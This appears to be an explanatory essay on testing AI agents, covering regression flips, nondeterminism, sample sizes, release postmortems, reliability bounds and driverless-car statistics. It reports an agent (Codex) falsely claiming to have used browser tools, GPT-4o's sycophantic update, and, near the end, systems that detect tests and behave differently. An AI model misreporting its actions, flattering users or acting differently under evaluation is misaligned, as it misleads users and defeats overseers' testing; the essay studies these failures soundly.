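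Invented claims are harder to handle. In one case, Codex reported that it had opened a browser's developer tools and watched the network traffic, although it had no access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls. A developer can script this false report in a test, but it isn't obvious how the harness should respond. The best option is probably to compare the agent's claims with its trajectory.

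The most common symptom was a wrong result with no crash or warning, which appeared in 108 of the 255 reports. These reports included 54 of the 67 cases in which the model ignored an instruction. A test that checks only whether the harness keeps running would pass in all 108.

### Whether scripted models hide the failures that matter

A critic could object that scripted tests remove what makes agents risky. A tester can script only the mistakes that somebody has thought of, while the real model may do something nobody expected. An agent could regularly refund the wrong order even if its harness had 100% coverage and a perfect mutation score.

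Defenders of scripted tests can reply that many real failures have little to do with the model's judgment. More than nine in ten of the reports Chen and colleagues analysed did not depend on what the model wrote. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, found a similar pattern in 8,710 developer discussions. Problems with ending a task, such as endless loops, accounted for 25.6% of the difficulties, and problems with tools, such as permission errors, for 14%. Conflicts between software versions affected more than 23% of projects. A step limit in the harness will end an endless loop even if the model started it.

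The harness's true share of agent failures may be lower than nine in ten, because people report a problem to a project when they think its programmers can fix it. Someone whose agent chooses the wrong flight may just rephrase the request, and that failure is never counted. One wrong payment may also do more damage than a hundred error messages. Still, the reports show that failures conventional tests could catch are common, and the low coverage figures suggest that developers could find many more of them before release. The critic is right about what scripted tests leave unchecked, which is a reason to add other tests while keeping these.

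Developers can also move some of the model's responsibilities into the harness. For example, the refund tool could check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer. Scripted tests could then show that it blocks refunds for other people's orders, whatever the model requests. But if orders 7 and 8 belong to the same customer, the check will not stop the agent from refunding the wrong one. The harness can enforce only conditions it can check against its records, and those records don't show which order the customer meant.

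Human review can catch some of the remaining mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production*, which draws on 20 case studies and a survey about 86 deployed systems, found that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Short runs are also easier to test from beginning to end with a script.

To test the model's own choices, the tester has to put the real model back. Kohl and colleagues do this partway through a conversation in a test of an assistant for drivers. A script supplies the agent's greeting and its request for a diagnosis of the vehicle, so every run reaches the same point. The driver then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the real model responds. The test passes only if the agent looks up the available appointments and books the right one. Because the model makes these choices itself, a pass is some evidence about it, although another run might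 turn out differently.

Kohl and colleagues recommend starting with the cheap tests of individual components, then testing how the components interact, and finally testing the whole agent. If an early test fails, developers can fix the harness before paying for calls to a real model. The team reached 96% coverage on the driver assistant, though the report included only 136 statements. They observed that faults were quicker to diagnose and tests were easier to reuse, but they did not compare their projects with similar ones developed without these methods.

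## Do regression tests still work when the model changes?

When programmers change one part of a conventional program, they can skip the tests that the change couldn't affect. A change to a model or its prompt can alter any answer, so developers have to rerun the whole suite. Because answers also vary from run to run, developers may need hundreds of runs to tell a real decline from chance. Regression tests still catch large drops in quality and faults that already have a test, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released changes that made their products noticeably worse despite passing extensive testing.

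### Why part of the suite is no longer enough

After a change to the door function, an engineer can find the affected tests by following the calls through the code. Sculley and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, explain why this doesn't work for a learned model. Training mixes the inputs together, so a change in the typical values of one input may change the weight the model gives to every other input. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a bank starts recording income more accurately and retrains its credit model. The new model may rely more on income and less on postcode, which can change the decision for applicants whose records stayed the same.

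A prompt change can similarly affect many behaviors, because the model processes the whole prompt on every request. For example, adding an instruction for the refund agent to write shorter messages could also affect which order it refunds.

Rerunning all the tests helps only if the expected answers are right, and developers often take them from the old version's output, which may be wrong. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured this risk in conventional code in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). They planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects and had a language model write regression tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. A developer who stores an old model's answers as the correct ones takes the same risk, and a better model may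 then fail a test by giving the correct answer.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a shop tries two versions of its refund agent on the same 1,000 complaints:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

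Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 3% of all complaints newly fail. The shop can't tell this from the two accuracy figures, which are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 of these negative flips.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which defined the measure for image classifiers, divides the negative flips by all cases, giving 3% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, giving 30/900, or 3.3%. The two rates differ much more if the old version was often wrong. If it had been right in only 30% of cases, the same 30 flips would be 3% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

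Changes in a model's answers matter to people who have learned when to trust it. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that even a switch from one wrong answer to another can cause trouble, because users may have found ways to work around the old mistake.

### How often updates cause flips

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, in text classifiers after even the slightest changes to training. Echterhoff and colleagues found them in larger models when they trained Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 on the same multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong. Slightly more must have gone from wrong to right, so about one answer in five changed between right and wrong.

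In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied model updates that application developers couldn't control. They used four prompts and five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to detect toxic comments. Across the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. The effect depended on the prompt. One update lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples.

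In 63.8% of the flips, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so most of them were not borderline cases. In a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the flips occurred in toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

Ma, Yang and Kästner recommend testing groups of similar cases, which they call slices, and raising an alarm when a group's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. Single cases flip between right and wrong too often to be useful alarms, and overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of cases got worse. But small groups give noisy results. Only about 19 of the toxic GitHub discussions concerned politics, so a single flip would move that group's accuracy by about five percentage points.

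These studies mostly compared one answer from each version, so some of the flips may be due to chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but it did worse in physics. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%.

Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change is too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. For the Llama models, it counts a change of two correct answers in ten as reliable, but if a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten attempts will differ by at least that much about half the time. However, about 71% of the questions counted as changed moved by at least four answers in ten. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so their rates may differ.

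### Attempts to prevent flips

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* tried two remedies, training the new model partly to imitate the old one and combining the answers of several models. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead blends the weights of the old and new models, which cut negative flips to as little as a third. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses flips that arise when developers train a language model on people's preferences.

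Echterhoff and colleagues train a small set of extra weights for the new model. They train this adapted model to follow the new version on tokens it predicts correctly and the old version on tokens it gets wrong. For the Llama update above, this cut negative flips by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10% of answers. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, so part of the reduction probably comes from the adapted model making fewer mistakes overall. The method works best when the two versions are about equally accurate. For one update to Microsoft's Phi models, it increased negative flips by 8%.

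A company that uses a model over the internet can't retrain it this way, but it could keep the old version available and send it the requests most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu looked for signs of those requests and found none that worked best on every task. Low confidence from the new model worked best on multiple-choice questions, while differences in the probabilities the two versions gave the same text helped more often on programming and harder mathematics.

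Ma, Yang and Kästner then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain. It was 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or at most three problems. In the other two, the good answers lost from the new model largely offset those recovered from the old one. This fallback also works only while the provider still offers the old model. When they wrote, OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models they studied for withdrawal.

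### Why the same input gives different answers

Much of the variation in a language model's answers comes from random token choice. Rounding can change the answers even at temperature 0, when the software always picks the most probable token.

If a computer keeps only three significant digits, it rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

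A test result can depend on how many other people are using the service at the same moment, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size varies with the load. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this as the main explanation, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a different batch size can lead the software to add numbers in a different order. Many people instead blame graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in any order. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Defeating Nondeterminism* shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result.

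The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. After the researchers rewrote the key operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 runs produced the same answer, but the software ran more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the less precise 16-bit formats often used made the variation nearly negligible.

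When repeated runs give identical outputs, developers can replay a failure and know that any new answer comes from a change in the system or its input. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also lists audit trails as a use for exact replay. But an updated model will have its own fixed answers, so some answers will still flip between versions. An agent's tools may also return different results on each run, even if the model is consistent.

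Making the output deterministic can hide a problem. If a right and a wrong answer are almost equally probable, the test will always show the same one, while a slightly reworded request may produce the other. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, single runs at temperature 0 showed no change for 42% of the questions that counted as changed over ten runs.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the program, and they normally try to repair it. Huo and colleagues observe that the results of agent tests also vary, but this variation comes from the system being tested, so testers have to compare pass rates over many runs.

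Suppose the old version of an agent passes 90% of runs and the new one passes 85%. The number of independent runs needed for each version is roughly

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025
  ≈ 680
```

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. With 100 runs per version, that chance falls to about 19%. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs.

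The cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 680 runs of each of the two versions would cost between $6,800 and $20,400. The paper's own experiments used simpler agents and cost about three cents a run, which would bring the total to about $41.

Testers can often learn more from the same number of runs by giving both versions the same cases. In the shop's table, results changed for 80 complaints, 50 for the better and 30 for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If the shop compares only the totals of 900 and 920, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

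Ten runs on each of 68 complaints provide less evidence about complaints in general than one run on each of 680, because some complaints are harder than others. Testing many groups separately can also produce false alarms. If a team checks 50 groups at the 5% level, on average two or three will appear to have changed even when none has.

### Stopping early

A tester who checks the results after every run and stops as soon as the difference looks significant will raise too many false alarms. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks. Bhardwaj applies the best-known one, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, to agents.

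Suppose the shop knows that the old version passes 90% of runs and wants to know whether the new one has dropped to 85%. The tester keeps a running score, starting at 0:

1. After each pass, add ln(0.85/0.90), which is about −0.057. A pass is slightly more likely if the rate is still 90%.
2. After each failure, add ln(0.15/0.10), which is about 0.405. A failure is 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 85%.
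3. If the score reaches 2.77, stop and report a regression.
4. If it falls to −1.56, stop and report no regression.
5. Otherwise, run the agent again.

The two limits correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a drop to 85%. Seven failures in a row would end the test, as would 28 passes in a row. On average, it takes about 125 runs if the new version is still at 90% and about 155 if it has dropped to 85%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 250. (Both figures are well below 680 because they take the old rate as known and look only for a decline.)

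If the budget runs out before the score reaches either limit, the correct verdict is "inconclusive". Bhardwaj treats this as a third result alongside pass and fail, and reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments on three agent tasks.

Bhardwaj also compares whole trajectories, using features such as which tools an agent called. This detected changes with 86% power where comparing passes and failures detected none. But an agent that uses different tools has not necessarily become worse, so someone still has to judge the change. Bhardwaj's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing trajectories that developers have already recorded, but recordings of the old model can't show what a new one will do.

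### Releases that passed their tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

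Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests. Experts tried the model by hand, and a few users tried it in a comparison with the old version. The automated results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The trial users liked the new version, but that is weak evidence that it wasn't sycophantic, because people often enjoy flattery.

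Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and began withdrawing it three days later. It has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when the measurements look good. Running the existing tests more times would not have helped, because none of them tested for the problem and the company overruled the experts' warning.

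Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes server faults from August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the software that translates programs for Google's chips, could remove the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic exposed this bug by removing an old workaround that its engineers thought they no longer needed.

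Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. The first bug was hard to detect. If a test normally passes 90% of the time and 0.8% of requests go wrong completely, the pass rate falls to 89.3%. By the statistics above, detecting that drop would take about 28,000 runs before the change and another 28,000 after it. The tests would also have to go through the live service, because a separate test server might never misroute a request. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

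Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, made to its coding agent in March and April 2026:

- **Less reasoning by default.** Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change after about a month. The tests had detected the decline, but they couldn't decide whether users would accept it.
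- **A memory bug.** The harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The bug got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle.
- **A prompt about length.** One addition told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

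Conventional testing could have caught the memory bug without a real model, but only if someone had thought to test an idle session. A scripted test could set the clock forward by an hour, continue for several turns and check that the harness still sent the reasoning produced since the break.

### What regression suites do catch

Large drops are easy to detect. In one of the updates that Ma, Yang and Kästner studied, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 51.8% when the instruction came after the comment. By the formula above, a suite of only 36 comments would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large.

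Strict requirements need less statistical analysis, because a single violation is a failure. After the stray characters appeared, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters to its release process. These checks can catch the same symptom even when a different bug causes it, but only if the symptom appears in the tested answers.

Regression suites can also help developers find the cause of a decline they already suspect. Anthropic found the damage from the length limits by removing lines from the coding agent's prompt and rerunning the tests to measure each line's effect. This works for prompts because developers can remove each line separately, but they usually can't remove a single lesson from a model's weights in the same way.

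Developers can still choose which tests to rerun when they change the harness. For example, if they change the refund agent's $100 check, they need to rerun only the tests that depend on it.

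## How far do test results predict failures in use?

If tests resemble real use, a long run of passes puts an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which many companies can run. Showing that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 342,000 years of testing. Driverless cars have now covered enough miles with passengers to show how often they injure people on city streets, but most of that evidence came after their release. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, no number of such tests can show how often it will fail in use.

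### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to get fewer than one complaint in 1,000 wrong. It tries the agent on *n* complaints and finds no mistakes. If the agent fails with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of that clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The shop can rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence once this chance is no more than 5%:

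```
(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run at $5 to $15, so 2,995 runs would cost roughly $15,000 to $45,000. If one run failed, the shop could still support the same claim, but it would need about 4,740 runs in total.

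The 95% is the chance that the test would catch an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks. Such an agent would still get through all 2,995 runs without a failure 5% of the time. The probability that this agent is good enough also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

Some safety requirements are loose enough to check by testing. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a network that detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots. Because the pilots are also watching for the signs, the safety analysis allows the network to contribute a failure in about 2 of every 10,000 flights. By the formula, about 15,000 flights without a failure would support that rate.

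In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter case, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure.

They also considered whether a program's repair history could shorten the wait. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

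Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester could check the same requirement in about 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. For such systems, testers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up on measuring whether the system meets the original one. Butler and Finelli liked neither option.

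### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with test results, to work out how much that knowledge can contribute. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

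```
R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. An engineer who can test for 1,000 hours but wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing has to be almost convinced that it is that reliable before testing starts.

A developer's good record is rarely strong enough to justify that conviction. If a team's method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is about 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

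Prior evidence is more useful for modest targets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an engineer states a limited belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the shop is 90% sure, from trials of a similar agent, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst case is then a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. About 830 clean runs would make the shop 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, instead of 2,995. If the shop had started only 50% sure, it would need about 3,270.

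The shop has to justify the 90%, because that figure replaces more than 2,000 tests. A cautious prior can also increase the amount of testing needed. For one claim about driverless cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as other statistical methods.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They were rejecting other writers' claims that they had set a fixed limit, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They suggested designing the software's surroundings so that no one has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. British nuclear regulators, for example, had draft guidance that designers should never assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands,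 which pushes them to add separate safety mechanisms.

### Where the assumptions fail

The zero-failure bound assumes that the tests are independent, that each kind of input appears as often in testing as in use, that the system stays the same, and that somebody recognises every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for learned systems.

Running each of 300 complaints ten times gives 3,000 results but not 3,000 independent tests, so the bound may be closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000. For a network with frozen weights, Pai points out that an identical input always gets the same right or wrong answer. Chance enters only through which inputs turn up:

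```
P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of  wrong(x) · P(x)
```

Here wrong(*x*) is 1 if the network gets input *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*x*) is how often that input occurs in use. The network in Pai's example receives 12 pictures of a sign as the aircraft approaches. Fog that hides the sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next, so the 12 pictures are not independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adjusts the calculation for such dependence, and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of separate failures.

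The formula also shows why the mix of inputs matters. Suppose the shop's tests are all in English, but 5% of its customers write in Spanish, and the agent gets a tenth of their complaints wrong. Those failures alone affect 1 in 200 complaints, five times the rate the shop thought it had ruled out. Before release, a company may not know who its customers will be. Fraud can also make a failure that was rare in testing common in use, because someone who finds a message that triggers an undeserved refund can send it repeatedly.

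Strictly speaking, each new version of a learned system is a new system. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long period without failures can show that this hasn't happened. A shop that wants the same assurance about each monthly release of its agent would have to repeat the 2,995 runs for each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise concludes that each version of a driverless car's software needs some testing on the road.

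A judge that wrongly flags 5% of good conversations would raise about 150 false alarms in 2,995 perfect runs, and a person would have to examine each one before the shop could claim to have seen no failures. If the judge misses a random tenth of failures, the bound on the failure rate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 900. But if it always accepts a polite refusal of a valid refund, the tests put no bound on how often that mistake happens.

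### Driverless cars

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. Under the zero-failure bound, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

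Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their fatality rate to within 20%. That requires data on about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release.

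Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same method needs far fewer miles to assess injury rates. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

The company that grew out of Google's project, Waymo, now carries passengers in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences:

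| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even allowing for the small number of serious crashes, 3 where 58 were expected is good evidence of a reduction of at least 85%.

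Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A car as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of causing none over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just meet the usual standard of evidence. RAND's estimate was therefore about right for deaths, but there is now far more evidence on injuries than test fleets could have supplied.

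These miles come from real use, which removes the biggest doubt about test driving, but some of the other assumptions still fail. Waymo combines results from many software versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it relies on other evidence to approve a new version.

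The human crash figures are uncertain too. Many drivers never report minor crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury figures, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This makes human drivers look worse, but the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not adjusted and show reductions at least as large. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) offers some independent support. It describes a study of roughly 50 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

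The comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on U.S. Route 101, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and to changes by Waymo, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

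The November incidents involved no injuries or crashes, so they would not have counted against Waymo in the table even if it had covered freeways. A low injury rate on city streets is compatible with a ban on freeways, because driving there provided little evidence about how the cars would treat a closed freeway lane, and the regulator was counting a kind of failure that the table left out.

### Agents that have to succeed every time

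An agent that completes 90% of its tasks can still be unreliable when it has to repeat the same task. If a customer gives it a task on eight occasions, and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who created the τ-bench benchmark for customer-service agents, call this measure pass^k, where *k* is the number of attempts. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which here is 99.999999%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep the one version that works, but not a shop issuing refunds, because one correct refund doesn't undo seven wrong ones.

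A tester who knows only the average success rate can't calculate pass^k. Consider two agents that both succeed in 90% of attempts:

| Agent | Success on one attempt | Success on all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The second agent is more useful, because the shop can find out which complaints the agent can't handle and give those to a person. To tell the two agents apart, testers have to run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, they can estimate pass^k for that task as the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, there are 45 sets, 9 of which exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. That is far from 43%, because ten runs are too few for a reliable estimate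 on one task, but the estimate becomes useful when averaged over many tasks.

Long tasks raise the same difficulty within a single run. Huo and colleagues note that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue. If each of 40 steps had a 99% chance of being right and any mistake ruined the result, the agent would succeed only 67% of the time. This estimate is too low for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, but it shows why testing the steps separately can make an agent look more reliable than it is.

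*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures to go with the average success rate. They cover whether an agent behaves consistently, whether it copes with small changes, whether its failures are predictable and how much harm those failures do. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) found that rewording tasks and making similar changes that preserved their meaning lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. It used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the size of the drop may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

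### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company may test an agent on a few thousand requests and then deploy it to handle millions. It needs to estimate the rate of failures that are probably too rare to show up in its tests.

Importance sampling is an old method that tests risky cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 1 complaint in 1,000 involves two orders placed on the same day, and the refund agent confuses the orders in a tenth of those cases. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so testing 3,000 random complaints would probably reveal no failures. If the shop instead tests 500 complaints about double orders, it will see about 50 failures, and it can multiply that 10% failure rate by the 1 in 1,000 frequency to estimate the overall rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance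 sampling beat random sampling on small models. To use the method here, the shop must already suspect that double orders cause failures and know how common they are.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to do without that knowledge. They start from the fact that a model has some chance of giving a harmful answer to almost any request, even if the chance is tiny. When the harmful answer is a particular text, a tester can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it. The forecast then works as follows:

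1. Calculate the probability of the harmful answer for each request in a test set.
2. Rank the requests and look at the riskiest ones.
3. Work out how quickly the risk rises as requests become rarer.
4. Extend the trend to the number of requests expected in use.

To extend the trend, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of how rare a request is and the quantity −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the probability of the harmful answer. This follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern:

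| How rare the request is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test set |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test set |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The chances in the first two rows are 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third from one row to the next, and the forecast assumes this continues. A company that tested 1,000 requests would have seen a highest risk of 1 in 10,000, but among a million requests it should expect one that fails about once in 15 attempts.

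Jones, Tong and colleagues report that such forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This is an advance on counting failures, since the zero-failure bound is based only on what hasn't happened yet. But the forecast still needs test requests that resemble those in use, and it assumes that rare failures continue the trend of milder ones. A failure with a separate cause, such as the Claude Code memory bug that appeared only in idle sessions, would not show up in the trend. Butler and Finelli had a similar worry about earlier forecasting models. Experiments can show that a model works where failures are fairly common, but this gives little reason to trust it where failures are too rare to check.

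### Systems that behave differently under test

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions-measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed its official laboratory test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during testing. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

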